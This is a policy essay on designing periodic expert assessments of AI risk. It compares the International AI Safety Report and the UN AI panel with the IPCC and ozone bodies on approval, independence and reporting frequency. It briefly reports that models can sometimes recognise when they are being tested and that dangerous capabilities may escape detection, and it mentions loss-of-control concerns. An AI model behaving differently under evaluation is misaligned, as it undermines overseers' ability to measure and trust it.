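# Designing periodic expert assessments of AI risk that stay useful for decades

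## What periodic assessments do and who now assesses AI risk

An assessment is a structured expert judgment of what existing evidence shows, written for decision-makers. When the subject keeps changing, the same body publishes new reports at intervals, each called an edition. Governments have relied on recurring assessments of climate change and the ozone layer since about 1990, and first commissioned one on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. Two international bodies now assess AI risk: the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in the United Kingdom, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025.

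### Working from other people's evidence

An assessment panel interprets existing research and does not run its own experiments. In July 2026, for instance, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compared two findings on how AI affects jobs in its *Preliminary Report*. Economists studying the United States had found relative employment declines of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while economists working with Danish data had found effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel judged that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, and warned that research does not yet support a clear conclusion about the labour market as a whole.

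Forecasters put a probability or a date on an event that has not happened. Assessment authors can use forecasts as evidence. The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe where AI might stand by 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. The report's executive summary calls all three plausible but, unlike a forecast, gives no probability for any of them.

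A safety audit is narrower. It checks one system, or one company's controls, against a standard, and auditors usually need access that outsiders lack. AI has had little auditing of this kind so far. According to the UN panel, developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share. This also limits assessment panels, which can consider only what someone has measured and released.

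Unlike regulation, an assessment binds no one, and both AI bodies deliberately avoid prescribing policy. The General Assembly asked its panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. Such restraint is hard to maintain. The UN panel, for example, calls a United Nations platform "one promising option" for hosting dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists. That comes close to a recommendation, and it favours the panel's own parent organisation.

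### The climate, ozone and biosafety bodies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for designing an assessment. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it completed six full assessments between 1990 and 2023. Appointed scientists rely on peer-reviewed literature and work in groups on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation. Delegates from 195 member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, agreeing each sentence with its scientific authors. The whole process typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*.

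Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to review those controls at least every four years from 1990, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Three panels supply that information: one on the state of the ozone layer, one on the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and one on the availability and cost of substitutes. The panels therefore report to governments that have agreed to consider their findings and can tighten the rules in response, whereas no comparable treaty exists for AI.

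Biosafety has no single equivalent. The US National Institutes of Health set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974 to review gene-splicing experiments, and in 2019 turned it into a committee with a broader remit over emerging biotechnologies. The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on biological research that others could misuse. Since 1999, a World Health Organization advisory committee has reviewed research on the remaining stocks of smallpox virus. These bodies mostly judge particular experiments and policies, so their work is closer to auditing than the IPCC's is. They are a useful precedent because they have long experience of reviewing a hazardous technology as the science changed.

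### What makes an assessment matter

Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether people act on an assessment. In *Information as Influence* (2002), Clark, Mitchell and colleagues studied how scientific assessments affect global environmental policy. They identified three qualities that audiences must see in an assessment before they let it change their decisions: salience, credibility and legitimacy. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on crisis warnings, David Cash and colleagues (2003) drew on more than 30 case studies to support the same three qualities, as did Mitchell's edited volume *Global environmental assessments* (2006).

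*From regional climate models to usable information* defines information as salient if it is relevant to its users' needs and helps them make good decisions. Information is credible if it meets the scientific community's standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. It is legitimate if the process that produced it was unbiased and fair, and considered the values, interests and concerns of the different parties. Information has to meet all three criteria at once, to a sufficient degree. Because audiences judge these qualities, an assessment's authors cannot certify them, and two audiences may disagree about the same document. The case studies come from environmental policy, and nobody has yet tested the scheme on a comparable series of AI assessments.

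Designers often gain one of these qualities by giving up some of another. The IPCC's approval procedure is the standard example. It adds a great deal of legitimacy, because governments find it hard to disown a summary after agreeing to every sentence. Pouget and colleagues credit the procedure with carrying climate findings directly into national and international policy. They also note that critics have accused the IPCC of publishing overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, which is a charge against its credibility. A five-to-seven-year cycle would also make an AI assessment much less salient, because significant changes in the field can occur within months or even weeks, as Yoshua Bengio wrote in the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025).

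The first AI assessment made different trade-offs. Its writers used only published sources they judged high quality, which protected its credibility, but they had no way to include classified or proprietary data, which contain much of the newest evidence. The UK government wrote the procedures alone and gave the chair full editorial control, which made the process faster but somewhat less legitimate. The Irish representative on the advisory panel recorded a dissent, calling the tone "excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically inclusive at once, so they proposed two. They relied on an expert workshop and comparisons with older bodies, so their conclusion is more an informed argument than a finding, but the conflicts they describe are real.

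An assessment that is used for decades must also meet demands that the three qualities do not capture. One is that its editions be comparable. Bengio and colleagues could report in 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help, reliably finish some coding jobs that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This comparison is useful because somebody measured the same kind of thing both times. Adoption figures are harder to compare. The February 2026 edition reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly, while the UN panel reported in July that over a billion use conversational AI weekly. A reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from growth and how much from the change in definition.

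Revisions also have to be visible. An official who acted on an earlier conclusion needs to know whether it still stands and, if not, whether it changed because of new evidence, a corrected mistake or a different set of authors. Bengio and colleagues open their 2026 edition with a good list of key developments in the world since the previous one. The list doesn't include changes to their own earlier judgments, which may be more valuable to someone following the series.

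Finally, the body has to survive, because a trend needs a later edition. The UK-led project began with a mandate of one year.

### The International AI Safety Report

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union backed the idea of a "state of the science" report. The UK commissioned Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, as the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) records. The mandate covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

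More than 30 people wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and over 100 experts contributed in some form. An Expert Advisory Panel commented on drafts, but the writing team kept full discretion over the content. The report lists panel nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union. The United States was not among the 29. According to figures that the UN panel cites, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Researchers at American universities are among the report's writers and senior advisers, so the absence of a US nominee matters more for its legitimacy in Washington than for its technical quality.

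The series has deliberately limited its scope from the start, leaving out narrower tools such as recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people. The 2026 edition is narrower still. It focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. In the foreword, Bengio explains that a tighter focus suits a domain of high uncertainty and complements other efforts, including the UN panel. As a result, anyone tracking the dropped subjects through this series now has only one full edition to consult.

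The UK government commissioned the report, and staff of its AI Security Institute run the secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The contributors' pages of the 2026 edition list reviewers, advisers and secretariat staff but no donors. The report came out of a wider series of AI summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as having informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. Bengio is a co-author of that paper, so it is partly an insider's account.

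### The UN panel

The General Assembly created its panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Assembly asked the panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It publishes one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs as it sees fit. The panel presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the same resolution set up.

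This remit is much wider than that of the Safety Report. It covers benefits as well as risks, and the *Preliminary Report* discusses topics from agriculture and child safety to the supply of computer chips. But the Assembly restricted the panel to the non-military domain, so the panel does not address autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI. The members have interpreted the restriction as also excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military, though they do discuss such misuse by non-state actors.

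The Assembly gave the panel no dedicated budget. It asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat within existing resources and encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, on condition that the contributions be made public. The *Preliminary Report* thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and adds that the panel could not have done its work without them.

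The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. They first met in March and finished that first report in about three months, after a three-day plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings. They call the report a baseline and say it does not attempt to cover every opportunity and risk. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the panel's press release of 1 July 2026. The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, which the panel's *Preliminary Report* page lists for New York in May 2027. After the first report, the panel also announced its first thematic brief, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

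The International AI Safety Report's key updates are short reports published between full editions. The second is the *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025). A third full edition had not appeared by early December 2026.

| Date | Series | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | International AI Safety Report | Interim edition |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | First full edition |
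| October 2025 | International AI Safety Report | First Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk |
| November 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | Second full edition |
| 1 July 2026 | UN panel | Preliminary report |
| 21 September 2026 | UN panel | First thematic brief, on AI agents and loss of control |
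| 2027 (planned) | UN panel | First comprehensive report |

The two bodies that Pouget and colleagues asked for in 2024 now exist, though not quite in the form they wanted. They wanted the UN to produce a broad report over several years, with governments deeply involved in the drafting, and an independent group of scientists to produce a narrow one every year. The General Assembly instead set up a panel of independent scientists that also reports every year. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the panel. This overlap makes coordination easier, but it also makes agreement between the two bodies worth somewhat less than two independent opinions.

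### The evidence dilemma

They agree on the central difficulty of the job, which both call the evidence dilemma. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

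The UN panel cites the Safety Report on this point but emphasizes the risk that evidence will come too late. In its executive summary, the panel writes that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions but may not get it until the time to decide has passed. Only later in the report does it add that deciding now means deciding with insufficient scientific grounding. The Safety Report's wording is the better guide because an official who reads only the panel's summary would miss the argument against acting too soon.

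AI companies have already faced decisions of this kind. In 2025, several tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Without proof either way, they released the models with additional safeguards. A regulator with the same test results would also have had to decide without proof. A year later, the UN panel reported that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

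Some of the delay is unavoidable, since some harms appear only after many people have used a system for some time. Much of it comes from difficulties in measurement. The UN panel lists several causes: developers see far more of their own systems than outsiders do, models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and a growing number of tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

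The UN panel nonetheless considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to tests of how a system carries out tasks in a changing environment, methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. But it also says that few organisations have invested enough in measurement to build such tests, that inspecting closed models depends on developers granting deeper access, and that there is no common standard for analysing how people use AI while protecting their privacy. Faster publication would get existing evidence to governments sooner, but it would not produce the missing measurements.

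## Deciding who sets the questions and who approves the text

Even when a panel only interprets existing evidence, choosing its questions and settling its wording are considerable powers. A designer can give them to different people. For example, governments could set the questions and leave the wording to scientists, or scientists could do both and leave governments to interpret the result. Most public argument about assessments concerns the wording, but the choice of questions comes first and can matter as much.

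### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC gives governments a formal role in both setting the questions and approving the text. Under the procedures appended to its governing principles (IPCC, 2013), the process begins with a scoping meeting that drafts an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers (the Bureau) nominate people to attend. The member governments then decide whether to commission the report, and they agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

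Governments can use the outline to keep a subject out of a report or bring one in. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter based on interviews and on observation of IPCC sessions, scientists had shown little interest in a 1.5°C limit on global warming before the Paris Agreement of 2015. Countries in the UN climate treaty then invited the IPCC to write a special report on it, and the limit became an established subject of research. This is a good argument for letting governments put questions to an AI panel, since an official request may lead someone to produce the missing measurements.

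Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, but the Bureau of the relevant working group picks the lead authors and can add experts who were not nominated. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and normally at least two authors from developing countries on each team.

The authors write a first draft and must set out any competing views that have significant scientific support. The draft then goes through three rounds of review:

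1. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally over eight weeks.
2. Governments and experts comment on a revised draft over at least eight weeks.
3. Governments comment on the draft summary for policymakers.

Each IPCC chapter normally has two to four review editors, who may not write or review the material they oversee. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, these editors make sure that authors properly consider every substantive comment and that real controversies appear in the text. Once the report is final, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website.

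Governments endorse different parts of the report in different ways. They "accept" the full report, meaning they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated its sentences. They "adopt" the longer part of a synthesis report section by section. They "approve" only the summaries for policymakers, line by line.

An approval session usually lasts about five days. Staff project the draft summary onto a screen, and the authors responsible for each passage come to the podium to explain the evidence behind it. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether each one is consistent with the underlying chapter. When delegates cannot agree, the chairs send the passage to a smaller contact group, where delegates and authors work out new wording. The full session then considers it, and any government can object again, including one that skipped the contact group.

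The IPCC approval session works by consensus, but a government that disagrees can ask to have its view recorded. This gives the other governments some leverage. In 1995 Saudi Arabia objected to text that a contact group had negotiated in its absence, then backed down when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

After governments approve the summary, authors make any changes it requires in the underlying chapters, according to the IPCC's description of its process. Governments' edits to a summary of about 30 pages can therefore affect a report of more than 1,000 pages.

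Governments do not use this power equally. Of the 195 whose approval the text carries, about 100 attend a typical session and roughly 30 do most of the talking. In the working-group sessions for the sixth assessment, the European Union and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Most countries send a single delegate, who cannot follow two contact groups at once or last through the all-night meetings at the end.

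### What governments cut in 2014

The best-known dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary of the fifth assessment's volume on mitigation (ways to limit climate change). The draft included figures comparing the emissions of countries grouped by income. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only developed countries had binding targets, and governments were negotiating the agreement that would follow it. Many developed countries wanted a new grouping, while some developing countries with fast-growing emissions wanted to keep the old division.

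The disagreement had begun years earlier, when large emitters resisted putting country categories into the report's outline. In the written review, one comment, in line with developed countries' positions, cited a study that attributed 48% of emissions between 1850 and 2010 to developing countries. China complained that the draft emphasised the years 2000 to 2010 and neglected longer trends and emissions per person. Both comments were largely about which periods and groupings to show. Scientists can calculate emissions for any grouping, but they cannot determine from the data alone which one is fair.

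A contact group met over three days without reaching agreement. To finish the summary, the session deleted four figures and all related paragraphs. Opponents of the income groups had said openly they feared policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations.

The full report kept the underlying analysis, and some of its authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. Another author, the economist Robert Stavins, posted a deleted section about international cooperation on his blog. But ministers, journalists and negotiators mostly read the summary, and the deleted material no longer had governments' endorsement.

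The record only partly supports the usual defence of approval, that governments cannot easily disown the result. In December 2018, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the special report on 1.5°C, two months after governments had approved its summary line by line. Approval did not commit them to supporting the report politically. But they were disputing the diplomatic endorsement, which is less damaging than disputing the findings.

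The procedure has other benefits. Most interventions lead to small changes in wording or order, and some of these make the text clearer. Delegates can also question the authors at length about what a finding means. Many delegates are climate negotiators, so they take what they learn into the treaty talks. *The Politics of Approval* describes how concepts and figures pass back and forth between the approval sessions and the talks. A purely scientific panel would struggle to get that much attention from officials.

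Approval sessions also cause problems by adding text. In the sessions for the fourth and fifth assessments, summaries grew by between 17% and 53% on average. The mitigation summary for the sixth assessment grew from 31 pages to 53, which makes it harder to use. Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times in that session to add the word "unabated" to sentences about reducing emissions. The word limits such a sentence to emissions that aren't captured, which leaves more room for continued use of fossil fuels.

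Because authors check every proposed change against the chapters, governments find it much easier to remove or blur a true statement than to insert a false one. Readers can therefore put considerable trust in what an approved summary includes, but an omission doesn't show that a finding is unimportant or uncertain. Such omissions would seriously weaken an AI assessment. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, and that such concentration could enable authoritarian capture. Under line-by-line approval, statements like these would be obvious candidates for deletion.

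### The ozone panels answer questions from treaty parties

In the ozone system, by contrast, the countries that have joined the Montreal Protocol, known as its parties, have a strong say in the questions and leave the answers to three expert panels: a science panel, a panel on environmental effects, and a technology panel that also covers economics. Under the protocol, the parties decide who sits on the panels and what the panels examine.

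The parties do not edit the findings. For the main scientific assessment, authors draft the chapters and outside scientists review them. A large group of authors and reviewers then meets for about a week to agree on the executive summary, without government delegates negotiating the wording.

The parties send the panels specific requests during and between these assessments. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas once common in refrigeration and foam, had been rising for several years although countries reported almost no production. That November the parties asked the science panel to report on the increase and the technology panel to investigate possible sources. A task force of the technology panel replied in 2019 that somebody had probably resumed making the gas for use in insulating foam. Each question fell within the panel's expertise, and the parties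 knew how they would use the answers.

Some requests are routine. When countries ask for exemptions to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, a committee of the technology panel reviews each application and recommends an amount, and then the parties decide. Other requests concern longer-term questions. In 2019 the parties asked the science panel to consider how reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might affect the ozone layer, and the 2022 assessment included a chapter on one such method, injecting particles into the stratosphere.

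This arrangement suits AI better than the IPCC's, because governments can make an assessment relevant to their decisions without negotiating its wording. It also separates kinds of evidence that a general report tends to mix, such as whether a safeguard works and what it costs a developer to install. The technology panel includes many experts from industry because they are best placed to judge those costs, though they may have a commercial interest in the answer.

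The ozone parties have a treaty that sets out how to use the answers and a limited list of chemicals to regulate. Both advantages would be hard to reproduce. Without them, an AI panel could receive 40 unrelated questions from 40 ministries, and its designer would need a rule for choosing among them. For example, the panel could accept only requests that several governments support and that specify the decision the answer will inform.

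### Who controls the text of the AI assessments

Neither AI body gives governments a vote on its wording. Bengio and the writers decide how to word the International AI Safety Report and what it covers within the summit mandate. The nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel cannot veto anything.

The advisers' main protection is that their disagreements can be made public. The report's procedures, as the UK government summarises them, call for efforts to build consensus and for an objective account of where and why experts disagree. If differences persist, the report can note dissenting views, as it did with the Irish objection to the interim edition. Publishing a dissent is a useful check because it lets readers judge the objection for themselves without letting the objector hold up the report.

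Full discretion makes the report faster to produce and lets the writers discuss uncertain scenarios that governments might want to soften. It also makes the report depend heavily on the chair, whom one government selected, and even a very good chair has favourite hypotheses. It would help to add review editors like the IPCC's, who are outside the writing team and confirm that the writers have dealt with the serious objections.

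The UN panel has 40 members and no single chair with final authority. The members elected their own co-chairs and, as UN experts on mission, have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. The panel says it exercised full discretion over the content of its *Preliminary Report*. The report expresses a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

That independence was contentious during the negotiations that produced the panel, which Tony Oweke describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in administrative and governance guidance, and more say in nominating experts. Countries of the global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on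 AI, so he is well informed but not neutral.

Governments agreed to keep the panel independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts they can fully achieve this, since four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. But excluding all such people would rule out many of those who know the most advanced systems best.

Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles for the UN panel, so the resolution they adopted did not set out how it would establish its rules of procedure and working methods. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, each have a plenary of member governments that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest and report approval, but the UN panel has no equivalent. This let the panel's members work quickly in their first year, but it also means they could be accused of making up the rules as they go. They should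 write the rules down before a controversial finding gives someone a reason to challenge them.

The most important gap is in outside review. In its account of how it prepared the *Preliminary Report*, the panel describes its own meetings and presents the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts. Leaving that consultation until afterwards is understandable for a first report written so quickly. For later editions, outside experts should see the draft before publication, and the panel should publish their comments with its replies. The IPCC already does this, and the panel could do it on a much shorter timetable without giving governments control of the text.

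The secretariat is another possible route of influence. According to Oweke, member states wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies rather than place it in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The *Preliminary Report* lists that office as the secretariat's coordinator, although the rapporteurs come from several other UN bodies. To protect the panel's independence, staff who help edit and draft answer to the panel on matters of substance.

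| Body | Who sets the questions | Who comments on drafts | Who has the last word on the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Member governments, when they agree the outline | Experts and governments | Governments, with authors checking accuracy |
| Ozone science panel | Treaty parties, through formal requests | Outside scientists | Scientists |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair and writers, within the summit mandate | Expert Advisory Panel and other reviewers | Chair and writers |
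| UN AI panel | Panel members, within the General Assembly's mandate | No procedure in the founding resolution | Panel members, by broad consensus |

Governments still have some control over both AI bodies through appointments. A government that dislikes a report cannot change the text, but it can try to influence who writes the next one. The terms of the UN panel's members all end in February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Influencing appointments is slower and less visible than editing a sentence, so the rules for appointments need as much care as the rules for approving the text.

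UN officials have nonetheless claimed more for the panel's work than this process can support. At the launch, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "fully independent". Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates its secretariat, said in a United Nations press release that the realities it described were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel synthesised other people's research, which is not the same as verifying it. Governments can also set the report aside quite easily, since none has agreed to it.

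### The two-track proposal

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports, with a different group controlling the text of each. Scientists and policymakers would write the slow UN report together, roughly on the IPCC model, and separate working groups could cover the subjects that mattered to different countries. Pouget and colleagues expected this report to be less scientifically independent, but thought the political engagement justified that.

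Independent academics would control the annual report, which would cover only advanced AI. Policymakers might endorse its questions but would otherwise have little input. The report would continue the UK-led one, with a permanent host, long-term funding and wider international participation. Pouget and colleagues considered the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of national AI safety institutes as hosts, but found none ideal. For instance, they rated the OECD strong on competence but mixed on inclusiveness, and the institutes' network weak on inclusiveness.

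They also looked at an intermediate model, the UN committee that assesses the effects of atomic radiation. Governments give it data, commission its reports and review its drafts, but do not approve the text. They thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

The General Assembly created a body closer to the radiation committee than to the IPCC, with even less government involvement in the drafting. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process could dilute the discussion of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving all member states.

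The first half of that warning has not come true so far. The *Preliminary Report* covers many subjects, but it discusses loss of control and malicious use directly, and the panel made AI agents and loss of control the subject of its first thematic brief. The panel had not included that topic in the examples of future briefs it listed in July. They also expected a UN report to be slow, and the panel produced one in months. But their prediction was about a process with deep government involvement, and the panel was quick partly because it had none.

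It is too early to judge the second half, about legitimacy, because nobody yet knows whether governments that have only received a report will rely on it when a decision requires sacrifices. Governments can discuss the findings at the annual Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs have briefed member states directly, according to a United Nations transcript. Neither gives officials the long, detailed exposure to the evidence that IPCC delegates get.

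The result is two fairly quick expert reports and no slow intergovernmental one. Governments have reasons not to add one now. Pouget and colleagues admitted that the IPCC model might be too ambitious for AI, and IPCC members have been deadlocked over the timetable for their next reports. An easier remedy is to give governments the role that the ozone parties have. The UN panel says that it will take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and is ready to take on new tasks from member states. Governments could use the Dialogue to agree a short list of questions each year, and the panel could publish an answer to each, even if the answer is "the evidence does not yet allow an answer". This would let governments help shape the report without giving them the power to delete its findings.

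### How independent the two assessments are of each other

The two AI assessments overlap beyond Bengio's role in both. Several people from the community around Mila, which helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, also contributed to the UN report.

The UN panel also uses the Safety Report as a source. It cites the 2026 edition for the claim that, without independent testing, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and again on the techniques driving progress in AI capabilities. Its reference list also includes the First Key Update. An official who found the point about goodwill in both reports might take it as confirmed, although the UN panel cites the Safety Report for it.

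A second panel adds less information the more its errors correlate with the first panel's. Suppose two panels each estimate the same quantity, with errors of the same typical size and a correlation of *r* between them. Averaging their estimates is as informative as averaging 2/(1 + *r*) independent ones. That is two if *r* is 0, about 1.3 if *r* is 0.5, and only one if *r* is 1. Nobody has measured *r* for the AI assessments, and most of their findings are not single numbers. But *r* is surely well above zero, because even panels with no members in common would read many of the same studies and rely on the same few groups that measure AI capabilities.

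The overlap is limited. Bengio is one of 40 UN panel members and shares the chair with Ressa, who has a very different background. Only a few of the 386 references in the *Preliminary Report* cite the Safety Report. Much of the UN report covers subjects that the 2026 Safety Report leaves out, such as bias and environmental impacts, so double counting is barely an issue there. Double counting matters most for the risks of the most advanced systems, where the reports overlap and the evidence is weakest.

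Some overlap is also deliberate and useful. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the two tracks share advisers, experts or staff, hold joint events and sign a formal agreement on how the UN would use the annual report. They also warned the UN against relying too heavily on that report as its only source on advanced AI. Shared members can prevent needless differences in definitions and tell one body what the other is about to publish. A shared chair is riskier than a shared adviser because a chair influences which questions come up, who drafts the answers and when discussion ends.

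The simplest improvement would be to give each body its own chair when the current terms end. Until then, each report could mark the conclusions that rely on the other report and cite the original studies wherever possible. Governments should ask experts who wrote neither report to review the few findings that might justify drastic action, such as a judgment that developers could soon lose control of an AI system.

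## Choosing how often to report

A panel's cadence is its schedule of full editions and any shorter reports between them. Frequent editions contain fresher evidence but leave outsiders less time to check it. They also take more of experts' time, which hundreds of scientists give to the IPCC for free, and more of readers' attention. Between February and September 2026, the two AI bodies gave officials three reports to read. A report is most useful shortly before a decision, but the panel rarely chooses when that decision is made.

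*Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, by the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, ties the IPCC's credibility to inclusivity and rigour, and its relevance to timeliness. These aims conflict because inclusivity and rigour take time. But a longer cycle doesn't produce rigour by itself, since that also depends on how the panel uses the time.

### The 2026 ozone timetable

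The Montreal Protocol's science panel produces an assessment every four years and is finishing the latest one. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which helps produce it, has published the schedule.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Scientists comment on a discussion paper; lead authors and review editors take up their posts | 2024 |
| Chapter teams form | January–February 2025 |
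| Authors submit rough drafts, and lead authors meet in York | April 2025 |
| Authors submit preliminary first drafts | 31 July 2025 |
| First external review | Mid-September to mid-October 2025 |
| Authors respond to comments, with the review editors | November–December 2025 |
| Authors submit second drafts | 31 January 2026 |
| Second external review | Late April 2026 |
| Last day for journals to accept cited papers | 1 June 2026 |
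| Authors complete the core report | 30 June 2026 |
| Panel review meeting on the executive summary, Geneva | 20–24 July 2026 |
| Panel submits the executive summary | September 2026 |
| Panel submits the full assessment | 31 December 2026 |

The work takes about 23 months from forming the chapter teams to delivery. Roughly 11 of those months, from the end of July 2025 to the end of June 2026, are spent mainly on checking and revising drafts. The steering committee and the outside reviewers both read each draft, and the authors need time to respond to them. A panel that wanted to halve the schedule would have to shorten this stage, probably by dropping one of the external reviews.

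The literature cut-off is 1 June, so the evidence will be at least seven months old when the full assessment arrives. Some may be older, because a paper accepted in May may describe measurements from the year before. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the summary is already available, while the full report is due at the end of the year. Most officials will read only the summary, whose evidence was fresher, at three to four months old when the panel submitted it.

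The timetable also allows six months between completing the core report and delivering it. Some of that time goes to the Geneva meeting and the summary, but an AI panel could probably shorten the rest without weakening the review. For example, it could post the finished chapters immediately and correct the layout later.

Ozone scientists can tolerate the delay because their subject changes slowly. Concentrations of a long-lived gas such as CFC-12 fall by about 1% a year or less, so a seven-month-old figure is still nearly right. When something changes quickly, as CFC-11 emissions did, the treaty parties can ask for a separate report.

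### How quickly an AI report goes out of date

Some quantities in AI grow exponentially. If a quantity doubles every *D* months, a report whose figure is *M* months old understates it by a factor of 2^(*M*/*D*).

The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts, and usually quotes the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. At that rate, a one-year-old figure is too low by a factor of about 3 to 8, and a four-year-old figure by a factor of about 116 to 4,096.

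The lower estimate seems closer to recent experience. In January 2026 METR repeated its analysis with more tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months, which means growth by a factor of about 7 in a year. The Safety Report compares the coding jobs that AI agents finish reliably, which is a stricter standard of success, and its comparison implies slower growth, to at least three times the starting level in a year. A designer should expect such estimates to vary with the standard and the period.

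People use an edition until the next one replaces it, so its evidence keeps aging after publication. If the gap between cut-off and publication is *L* months and the interval between editions is *T* months, the evidence is *L* months old when the edition comes out and *L* + *T* months old when the next one does. This table applies the UN panel's range to the ozone schedule and to two faster ones.

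| Schedule | Age of evidence at publication | Age just before the next edition | Error at publication | Error just before the next edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every four years, seven-month gap | 7 months | 55 months | 2 to 3.4 times | About 230 to 14,000 times |
| Every year, three-month gap | 3 months | 15 months | 1.3 to 1.7 times | 4.4 to 13 times |
| Every six months, two-month gap | 2 months | 8 months | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 2.2 to 4 times |

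A panel can also use the formula to choose how often to report. To keep a figure within a factor of two, it has to replace the figure before the evidence is *D* months old. Here that means every four to seven months even if the panel could publish instantly, so an annual report is too infrequent.

A panel can greatly reduce the error by publishing the trend along with the figure, so that readers can extrapolate. Readers will still be unsure of the doubling time. After one year, projections based on four-month and seven-month doubling times differ by a factor of about 2.4, which is small enough for many decisions. After four years they differ by a factor of 35, and the trend itself may have ended by then. For fast-moving measures, a clearly stated trend is therefore enough to keep an annual edition useful, but not a four-yearly one.

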